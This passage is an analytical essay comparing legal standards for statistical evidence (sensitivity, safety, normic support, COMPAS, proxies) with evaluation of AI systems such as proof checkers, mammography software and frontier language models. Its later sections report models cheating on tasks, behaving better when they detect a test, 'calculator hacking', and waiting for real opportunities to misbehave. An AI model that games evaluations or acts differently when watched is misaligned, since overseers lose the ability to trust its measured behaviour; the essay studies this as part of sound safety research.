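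Martin Smith gives counterexamples to sensitivity itself. In one, people carry 100 televisions out of a shop during looting, but the till recorded only one sale. Joe was carrying one of the televisions, so the probability that he stole it is 99 percent. Suppose he hadn't planned to get a television and took one only because he saw others doing so. If he had not stolen it, he would have gone home without one, and there would be no evidence against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive, but it still seems too weak to convict him. Insensitive evidence can also be acceptable. A witness with a grudge might truthfully report a Blue Bus, although she would have named that company whichever bus she saw. A court that did not know of the grudge could properly accept her evidence.

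Enoch and Spectre, in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law* (2019), reply that they never claimed sensitivity mattered in every case. A single counterexample does not show that sensitivity is unimportant, just as a smoker who never gets cancer does not show that smoking doesn't cause it. This is a fair defense of sensitivity as an explanation of people's intuitions, but a judge ruling on Joe's case needs to know whether it is an exception.

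### Safety

A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in similar situations where the person still holds it. Sensitivity instead depends on whether the person would still hold the belief if it were false. Someone who reads the time from a clock that stopped at 8:14 may happen to be right, but reading it a minute later would have given them a false belief. A finding against the Blue Bus Company based on market share alone is also unsafe, because the bus could easily have belonged to another company.

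A belief can be safe without being sensitive. Suppose you drop a bag of rubbish down a chute and believe it has reached the basement. Your belief is insensitive, because you would still hold it if the bag had got stuck. But if bags hardly ever get stuck, your belief is safe, and most people would say you know where the bag is. Some philosophers take this example, from Ernest Sosa, as a reason to prefer safety to sensitivity.

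Safety depends on which situations count as similar. A winning lottery ticket differs from a losing one only in its number, so a win seems a close possibility however unlikely it is. A court would need to justify using a test that can treat very unlikely errors as close possibilities. If a remote chance of error makes one verdict unsafe while a much larger chance leaves another safe, it is hard to see why the convicted person should accept the second.

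### Errors that need explaining

On Martin Smith's own account, evidence gives *normic support* to a claim if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If the eyewitness was wrong about the bus, there must be an explanation. She might have lied or hallucinated, or another company might have copied the logo. But if we relied on market share and were wrong, there may be nothing to explain, because 30 percent of the buses belong to other companies and this was one of them. Smith proposes that courts should find someone guilty or liable only if the evidence as a whole gives normic support to that finding.

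This test has a practical advantage over sensitivity and safety because a court can apply it without first knowing whether the defendant is guilty. The 99 televisions do not give normic support to Joe's guilt, whatever he did.

Requiring normic support also has drawbacks. An eyewitness's claim can have normic support even when it is improbable, for instance if many different things could have interfered with her view. Martin Smith therefore suggests that courts might use a probability threshold as well. Enoch and colleagues ask why the law should care whether a mistake needs explaining, since a wrongful conviction does just as much harm if it has no explanation. Smith leaves this question open.

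### DNA is statistical too

DNA evidence is the hardest practical test for these accounts. Suppose that a profile from a crime scene occurs in one person in a billion. The police search a database, find a man who matches and discover nothing else about him. Before the search, he and each of 10 million other people were equally likely to have left the sample. On average 0.01 of the others would share his profile, so if the laboratory made no mistake, the probability that he left the sample is about

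1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

This is the same figure as for John in the stadium, but American courts have convicted people on little more than such a match.

| Account | Market share | Honest eyewitness | DNA match alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | Fails | Passes | Passes if he left the sample |
| Sensitivity | Fails | Passes | Passes if he left the sample |
| Safety | Fails | Usually passes | Depends on whether a chance match counts as a close possibility |
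| Normic support | Fails | Passes | Fails, since a chance match needs no explanation |

One of Thomson's examples closely resembles a DNA match, though she did not discuss DNA. A witness sees a killer with four unusual features, which one man in 10 million has. Among a billion men there would be 100 like him, so the features alone make any one of them 1 percent likely to be the killer. If a fifth feature is so rare that only one living man could have it, she thinks the testimony becomes individual evidence against him, so on her view a strong enough statistic can become the kind of evidence she wanted. Martin Smith accepts that his standard would block convictions that rest on a database match alone, and says one could treat this as a reason to reject either the convictions or the standard.

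Others think that courts undervalue statistics. In *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (2019), Ross argues that critics judge courts by norms meant for individual inquirers, although the legal system has broader aims. This argument has considerable merit, because a court that always refuses to act on market share leaves most victims, those hit by Blue Bus, without compensation from the company responsible. But it does not solve the incentive problem in the stadium case, where a court could be right 99 percent of the time and still give nobody a reason to buy a ticket.

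### Safety for models

Vandenburgh applies safety to machine learning. The argument has three premises:

1. To trust a model is to treat its output as sufficient for belief, without further inquiry.
2. It is appropriate to do that only if one is in a position to know that the output is correct.
3. Knowledge requires a belief that is safe.

A trustworthy model must therefore give outputs that could not easily have been wrong. This is stronger than computational reliabilism's requirement that an algorithm's outputs be true most of the time.

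Suppose a model identifies gulls partly by the water behind them. To check whether a correct answer was safe, one can replace the gull with a warbler and keep the water. If the model still labels the image a gull, the original answer could easily have been wrong. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test by combining healthy lungs with the background of X-rays from COVID-19 patients.

Safety does not require a model to ignore irrelevant features altogether. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and that also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 as well. The model calculates

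z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. An explanation tool might rightly report that y affected the calculation, but the answer is always correct. A suspicious explanation is therefore a reason to test a model, and does not show that its outputs are unsafe.

Safety also depends on where people use the model. Suppose a model detects 90 percent of COVID-19 cases but also wrongly reports COVID-19 in 90 percent of patients with SARS, a related disease, and in nobody else. At one hospital, 200 patients have COVID-19 and one has SARS, so about 0.5 percent of the positive results are wrong. At another, 200 have COVID-19 and 50 have SARS, so 20 percent are wrong. On Vandenburgh's view, even the correct diagnoses at the second hospital are unsafe, because any of those patients could easily have had SARS instead. Similarly, a weakness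 that only a deliberate attacker could exploit matters only where such attacks are likely.

These two examples differ in what counts as a close possibility. For SARS, Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is close if it is probable enough at that hospital. By that measure, a warbler over water might be too rare to count, and the gull model would be safe wherever the birds keep to their usual habitats. Safety would then mean little more than a low error rate on cases like the present one. Counting rare combinations as well would make the test more demanding, but someone would have to decide which ones matter. Vandenburgh accepts that distance between possibilities has no ready mathematical definition. Moving a patient a few centimetres, for example, changes most of the pixels in an X-ray but barely changes the situation.

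### Admissibility or verdict?

Writers on the proof puzzle often conflate whether jurors may hear statistical evidence with whether it is enough for a verdict. Johnson King separates the two questions and argues that neither sensitivity nor safety could work as a test of admissibility. Only a true belief can be sensitive or safe, so a judge would have to know that the defendant was guilty before finding that evidence of guilt is sensitive.

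Courts sometimes exclude statistical evidence, and Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* (2015), find that they often do so even when it is as probative as individual evidence. Martin Smith identifies three reasons in the case law: the figures had a doubtful basis, jurors were likely to overestimate them, or the judge thought them irrelevant. A doubtful basis is an ordinary ground for exclusion under Rule 702, as is the danger of misleading jurors under other rules. Irrelevance is harder to defend, because a market share of 90 percent makes it more likely that the company owned the bus.

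Market-share evidence can be valuable when combined with other evidence. Suppose a witness saw the bus at dusk and thinks it was blue. Such witnesses report blue for 80 percent of blue buses and 20 percent of others, a likelihood ratio of 4. The market share alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that it was a Blue Bus, and the testimony raises them to 36 to 1, or about 97 percent. A judge who excluded the market share would withhold information jurors need to weigh the testimony properly.

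The proof puzzle therefore mainly concerns verdicts. It gives a court reason to hesitate before convicting someone on a model's output alone, but not to keep the output from the jury. A judge needs no theory of knowledge to exclude model A's result at the hospital where every scan has the marker, because that result does not distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

### Accurate but forbidden

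Some evidence is inadmissible even though everyone agrees that it is informative. The oldest example is character evidence. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a party from using a person's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. A prosecutor cannot normally argue that a man committed a burglary because he is the kind of person who commits burglaries. The rule has exceptions, and past crimes may be admitted for other purposes, such as proving a motive. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that character evidence is excluded out of concern that jurors will give it too much weight, not because it is irrelevant.

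Enoch and colleagues discuss another justification, from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. When someone is deciding whether to commit a crime, his character and record are already fixed. If courts convict him because of his character or record, his decision makes less difference to whether he is punished, much as John's decision to buy a ticket made no difference. The argument is limited because the prospect of a damaging record also discourages a first offence. The argument may help explain why judges may consider character at sentencing, but juries usually may not consider it when deciding guilt.

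The rule would apply to a model in the same way. If a prosecutor offered a high COMPAS score as evidence that the defendant had committed the burglary, a perfect validation study would not help, because the objection would be to inferring his guilt from his record.

*Buck v. Davis* (2017) concerned race. A Texas jury had convicted Duane Buck of murder and could sentence him to death only if it found he was likely to be violent in future. His own lawyer called a psychologist who thought Buck probably would not be. But the psychologist also listed race among the statistical factors and testified that being black increased the probability of violence. The jury sentenced Buck to death.

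The Supreme Court ruled in Buck's favour because no competent lawyer would have presented such evidence about his own client, and because there was a reasonable probability that it had affected the sentence. The decision was therefore about ineffective counsel and did not create a rule of evidence. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are", and that it would be plainly unconstitutional for a state to argue that a defendant's race made him dangerous. None of this depended on whether the psychologist's statistics were accurate, so a larger study with a lower error rate would not have made the testimony acceptable.

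### Sex in a secret formula

A Wisconsin court reached a different result about sex in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process, partly because it took account of his sex.

The state's supreme court rejected the argument. It accepted that men reoffend more often on average, and reasoned that including sex made the scores more accurate and so served a legitimate purpose. It also found that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on his sex. He had not argued that COMPAS violated his right to equal protection, so the court did not decide that question. It allowed judges to consider the scores but not to treat them as decisive, and required warnings, including one that the formula was secret.

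Secrecy also affected the argument about sex. Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS used sex only to compare offenders with others of the same sex. Neither the defense nor the court could examine the formula to find out who was right.

It might have helped to enter Loomis's answers into the program twice, once as a man and once as a woman. Suppose his answers would put him in the top 30 percent of men for risk but the top 10 percent of women, because women's raw scores are usually lower. Changing his sex to female would then make him look riskier if the state was right and less risky if Loomis was right. The experiment would need only a working copy of the program, but it would not be conclusive, because a program that used sex in both ways might give the same result for both sexes.

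### Proxies

Developers can remove sex or race from a model's inputs, but the model may still use it indirectly through a *proxy*, a permitted feature that stands in for a forbidden one because the two are correlated.

Suppose that a population consists of two equally large racial groups, and that the police rearrest 30 percent of released offenders from the first and 10 percent from the second. A model knows only which of two districts an offender lives in. In the first group, 80 percent live in the north, and in the second, 80 percent live in the south. Within each group, the district makes no difference to the chance of rearrest. The model will learn these risks:

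north: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

south: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

The first group's average predicted risk is then 23.6 percent and the second's is 16.4 percent, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. If the model had known everyone's race, the gap would have been 20. More generally, if the permitted features identify the group correctly for a share q of each group, the gap is

20 × (2q − 1)².

With enough other details, such as schools and jobs, q might reach 0.95. The gap would then be 16.2 points, so the model would recover most of the effect of race without receiving race as an input.

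A feature can correlate with group membership without being a proxy in this sense. Previous convictions may be more common in one group, but if they also predict rearrest within each group, they carry information of their own, unlike the district in the example. The law generally lets judges consider them at sentencing. Many real features are somewhere in between. An arrest record, for example, reflects both what a person did and where the police patrol. Whether a court should disregard it is a legal and moral question that can't be settled by measuring accuracy.

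Vandenburgh mentions race, gender and age among the shortcuts that a model might learn. Treating them as shortcuts helps in finding them but may suggest the wrong remedy. A hospital marker is a bad basis for a diagnosis because it stops working at other hospitals, whereas race would remain a forbidden ground even if its correlation with rearrest were the same everywhere.

### Which objection testing can answer

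Testing can largely answer the first objection. In a medical case, researchers could collect two X-rays of each patient from the same machine, one taken during pneumonia and one after recovery. If the network reports pneumonia only in the first of each pair, its answers probably depend on something that changed with the illness, and would have been different had the patient been healthy. The researchers do not have to identify the feature responsible. The test could still be misleading if something else changed too, such as the presence of a chest tube. The researchers would have to suspect the tube and test for it, but they would not need access to the network's calculation.

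On Martin Smith's view, evidence gives a claim normic support if we would need an explanation should the claim turn out false despite the evidence. A witness's mistake needs such an explanation. If a well-tested network wrongly reports pneumonia in 1 healthy patient in 100, it is unclear whether a particular mistake also needs one or is just one of the expected errors. A test that counts mistakes cannot settle this, so on Smith's view a court might want other evidence before it rests a verdict on the network.

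To enforce a ban on a ground such as race or sex, a court usually needs to know which features the model uses. When the banned feature is a separate input, as sex was in COMPAS, someone can change it and see whether the score changes. This test doesn't work when the model uses a proxy, because there is no separate input for the banned feature. One could compare average scores by race, but a difference might come from previous convictions, and equal averages might hide effects that cancel out. Comparing only people with similar convictions helps, but someone must still decide which features are legitimate grounds for a difference.

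In an opaque network, those features may not have names. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital system from most parts of an image. If a model picked up a forbidden characteristic in the same way, there would be no column of data to delete.

A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by regulating outcomes instead. For example, it could require that a risk score wrongly label the same share of each racial group as dangerous, which anyone with enough recorded outcomes could test. But a model could meet this requirement while using race, or fail it without using race, so the requirement would not enforce a ban on using race.

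Where certain grounds are forbidden, an interpretable model has an advantage over an equally accurate opaque one. Garrett and Rudin's three-line rule for predicting rearrest applies one of its conditions only to men aged 18 to 20. A defense lawyer can see this by reading the rule, and can challenge the use of sex without running any tests.

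## The legal criteria applied outside court

A hospital buying diagnostic software and a company about to release a language model both have to decide whether to rely on a model that nobody can explain. The rules of evidence do not bind either of them, but most of the legal doctrines can be restated as questions that anyone could ask about a predictor.

### Six questions

| Question | Where it comes from in law |
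|---|---|
| Can someone check the output without trusting the process? | In *Da Silva Moore*, the software only found emails that people could then read, so Rule 702 did not apply |
| Did anyone test the predictor under the conditions of use? | Fit, Rule 702(d) and validity as applied |
| Can someone, or the system itself, change the feature that the predictor relies on? | The Ninth Circuit's caution about research done for a lawsuit |
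| Are the feared errors too rare for the sample to show? | The error rate factor in *Daubert* |
| Are some grounds forbidden? | The rule against character evidence; *Buck v. Davis* |
| Can the people affected contest the result? | Cross-examination and disclosure |

If people can check each output, most of the other questions matter much less, because nobody has to rely on the predictor's record. Otherwise, they need an error rate and reasons to think it applies to the case at hand. Rules against using certain grounds and the right to contest a result matter even when the predictor is accurate.

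The question about changing a feature matters because a feature can predict well until someone has a reason to change it. Job applicants may learn which words raise their scores in a screening program, and a language model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. No legal doctrine matches this question exactly. The closest is the Ninth Circuit's view, in the 1995 Bendectin ruling, that research done for a lawsuit is more likely to be biased.

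### A proof that a computer has checked

AI systems can now write mathematical proofs in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. One widely used proof assistant is Lean:

1. Someone states the theorem in Lean's formal language, along with any definitions it needs.
2. The AI system searches for a proof by any means it likes, and writes it out in the same language.
3. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules. It rejects the proof if even one does not.

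The kernel checks the proof itself, so a proof that passes is valid even if the AI system guessed it, and nobody needs to know how often the system is right or how it found the answer.

The checker's error rate matters, especially if the AI system is usually wrong. Suppose the system makes 1,000 attempts, of which one is correct. A human referee who wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 faulty proofs would accept the correct proof and about one faulty one, so about half the accepted proofs would be wrong. With a computer that wrongly accepts only 1 faulty proof in a million, about 1 accepted proof in 1,000 would be wrong. An AI system that makes enough attempts may also produce a faulty proof that passes because of a flaw in the checker. Running a second checker written by different people reduces this risk.

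Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem means what people think it means, which is a problem of fit. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its program never lets an account go below zero. A programmer records all amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and states the theorem as "the balance minus the withdrawal is at least 0". Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 and accepts a one-line proof. But the theorem would be true even if the program let customers withdraw any amount. So someone has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof, which may be thousands of times longer.

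The remaining questions are easy to answer for a proof. Anyone who doubts the result can rerun the checker, and no rule forbids relying on particular grounds to decide whether a theorem is true.

Most outputs are harder to check. *From Process to Evidence* (James Bryan Williams, 2026) considers legal documents that lawyers draft with AI. Invented citations are easy to catch, but if the AI missed the most important precedent, nothing in the document shows this, and the lawyer can find out only by redoing the research.

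### Breast screening with AI

AI-supported breast screening has the same imbalance. Further tests will usually show whether a woman who is called back has cancer, but nobody checks a woman who is told that all is well, so a missed cancer may be found only when she develops symptoms. Doctors therefore cannot rely on checking each output and need to know how often screening misses cancers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the results of a large Swedish trial. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software decided which mammograms needed one radiologist and which needed two, and it marked suspicious areas for them. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before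 the next one is due. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) give the main figures:

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
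| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial measured how well the radiologists and the software performed together, as Schmidt and Blatt's criticism of computational reliabilism would require. It did not need an explanation of how the software reached its scores.

Even a trial of this size recorded few interval cancers, the most important errors. The rates correspond to about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. By a rough calculation, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than the standard method, and the result supports that.

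The figures for sensitivity look more impressive, but they need some care. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so one can work backwards from the table:

AI group: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

other group: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Higher sensitivity does not by itself show that patients benefited from AI-supported screening. The AI group had about 1.4 more cancers detected per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of the additional cancers anyway, and others might never have caused harm. Still, finding a cancer earlier can save a life, and the AI group also had fewer invasive and large interval cancers, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

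The trial tested the software in real use in Sweden, which makes it much better evidence than a test on stored images. But in the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so an American hospital would be comparing the software with a different standard practice. The subgroup results are reassuring about differences between patients. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without it.

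People can change the features that the software relies on, even when no one is trying to evade detection. A manufacturer might change how its scanners process images, and the defect detector that Kauffmann and colleagues studied failed after a similar change. The software's developer might also release a new version that nobody has tested in Sweden.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance in December 2024 on predetermined change control plans, which cover updates to AI devices. A manufacturer can submit a description of the changes it expects to make, its method for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This is a sensible way to approve versions that do not exist yet, but it depends on the tests in the plan. If all the test images come from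 one hospital, an updated model could pass by relying on a marker on that hospital's images.

Medicine forbids fewer grounds for a decision than criminal law does. A screening programme may consider a woman's age because age affects her risk. But doctors do not accept every accurate predictor. In 2021, American kidney specialists recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that left out race, which earlier formulas had included.

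A woman who wants to contest her result can ask another radiologist to look at the same images. This right is most useful to women who have been called back, because a woman whose cancer the clinic missed has no reason to ask.

### A language model that may recognise a test

Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), developers give it tasks in which it could cheat, deceive someone or help a criminal, and count how often it does. They can check what it did in each test, but they want to know how it will behave with real users. They can predict that from the tests only if the model behaves similarly in both settings.

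Unlike mammography software, a language model can sometimes tell that it is taking part in a trial. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task on which they could cheat. In one of two conditions, the instructions began with an extra sentence: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of attempts without the sentence and 53 percent with it. For the newer Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. A developer who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the sentence would have underestimated its rate of cheating without the sentence by a factor of nearly five. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice called the results very tentative.

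In earlier tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved more. This suggests that awareness of the tests had been improving its scores, although suppressing those features could have had other effects. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

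Safety tests can make models look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its performance substantially. Giving it a false purpose made its performance worse.

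These findings may be compatible with peralice's. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour. In both experiments, the model's responses may have depended on what the test appeared to be about. Either way, a developer cannot correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount, because the score could be too high or too low.

Pfungst dealt with a similar problem by changing what the horse could see. Researchers can likewise add or remove signs of a test, but they cannot remove all of them. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that a test has to be safe, whereas a useful deployment gives the model some power to do harm. Suppose a test lets a model transfer money between imaginary bank accounts. If the model can tell that they are imaginary, the developer could remove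 that clue only by using real accounts, which would make the test dangerous. The model would not have to recognise every test either, because it could misbehave only on the few occasions when it was sure that an opportunity was real.

This difficulty is worse than the usual gap between a validation study and a case. A laboratory that has tested DNA software only on large samples can still test it on small ones, but a developer cannot safely test an untrusted model under fully realistic conditions, because those conditions would include the opportunity to cause real harm.

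### Using real conversations as tests

Developers can still make their tests much more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI tried on its GPT-5 series:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
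2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have another model look for misbehaviour in the answers, including new kinds.
4. Use the rate of each kind as a forecast, and compare it with the actual rate after release.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons. A set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13. The new model also showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as it did in real use. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

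The largest error concerned a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as the tools available to the model. So although the conversations were real, the test still differed materially from the conditions of use.

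Rare misbehaviour is also a problem. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. If a model gives a billion answers, a fault just below that threshold could appear in nearly 30,000 of them. That may be tolerable for a rude reply but not for help with a biological weapon. To rule out a fault that occurs more than once in a billion answers, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure. Even then, a sample of ordinary conversations might contain none of the situations in which the model would do serious harm.

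The question about forbidden grounds has little to do with this kind of evaluation. It would matter if a bank used the same model to decide who gets a loan, and the safety tests would probably not answer it.

### Safety cases

Tests alone cannot settle whether a frontier model is safe, so some developers plan to make a broader argument called a *safety case*. It gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The first formal safety cases appeared in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

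OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, presents safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a system that requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Training takes place without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

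A stop order limits the harm from a wrong prediction, so the developer does not have to rely entirely on test results. Courts cannot correct a mistaken verdict as quickly. A stop order still depends on a person or monitoring system noticing the problem first, and that detector has its own error rate.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that many of AI researchers' safety cases so far treat a model as safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, not merely because test planes did not crash. They also found a published framework that uses test evidence as direct support for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack", without an argument to connect the two. A judge would recognise this as the kind of analytical gap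 described in *Joiner*.

The comparison with aircraft has a weakness. Engineers can often calculate how a change to an engine will affect the stress on its parts, but nobody can calculate in the same way how a change to the training data will affect a language model's honesty. A record of careful decisions during training would still help, for example by showing whether the model had been trained on similar tests. But the developer would have to test the model to measure the effect of most of those decisions.

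The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection. He argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development until the system is retired. They accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its writers had already decided. There is a similar danger when a lawyer hires an expert, but in court the other side can challenge the expert's report.

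### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

A court decides what happened on one past occasion, while a regulator decides about many future uses and can accept errors that a later step will correct. A screening programme that tests a million women with a specificity of 98.5 percent will produce about 15,000 false alarms, most of which end after further tests. The regulator can also monitor the error rate after approval and withdraw the device if it rises, whereas a court seldom learns whether its verdict was right.

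The distinction between admissibility and weight has no good counterpart outside court. A judge can admit imperfect evidence partly because jurors will hear about its faults before they decide. When a company releases a model, users see its answers without hearing an expert criticise how it was tested. A standard strict enough for admitting evidence may therefore be too lenient for releasing a model. A company can partly make up for this by releasing the model to a few users first.

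Refusing to rely on a model also has different consequences outside court. If a judge excludes the only evidence for a claim, the party with the burden of proof loses. If a hospital rejects the screening software, somebody still has to read the mammograms, and in the Swedish trial two radiologists without AI found a smaller share of the cancers. The hospital should therefore compare the software's errors with those of the alternative, which Rule 702 does not require.

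Above all, courts have an opposing party with a reason to object, though that party's power is limited. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) counted 24 cases with disputes over the source code of the DNA program TrueAllele, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. Whether a court applied Frye, Daubert or another test made little difference. Still, the defendants could request disclosure, and a judge had to rule on the request.

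When a developer evaluates its own model, usually nobody acts as an opponent to challenge the evidence. Outside evaluators generally cannot see users' private conversations, which OpenAI regards as the most informative evidence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that a public collection of conversations gave weaker but still useful forecasts, so outsiders can do part of the work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, with protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors are the closest thing to an opponent that OpenAI has, but they need its invitation, whereas a defendant's lawyer can attack the prosecution's evidence without its permission.

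Without an opponent or good evidence, institutions tend to rely on procedure. James Bryan Williams studied the rules and guidance on AI for New York's courts and lawyers, and found that they repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has measured, and require training, checklists and human review instead. He gives the example of a law firm where a lawyer filed invented material despite a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output.

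His remedy comes close to applying the law of evidence to AI evaluation. He derives requirements for testing legal AI tools from the New York documents and a proposed federal evidence rule that they cite. Evaluators should measure failure rates separately for each task, repeat the tests when a tool changes, and let users run the tests on their own documents. Users should be able to set a maximum failure rate for each task.

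Williams also argues that statistical methods do not apply to newly drafted documents, which could undermine the plan. Lawyers can sample a fixed set of emails to estimate how often software sorts them wrongly, but he says a new document is not a sample from anything. This goes too far, because evaluators could have a tool draft 500 briefs and count how many omit an important precedent. That would give the kind of failure rate he asks for. It would not show whether the next brief was complete, but a lawyer could use it to decide how much to check. A harder problem is that lawyers often disagree about which answer is correct, and Williams does not say who should settle such disagreements or how low a failure rate has to be.
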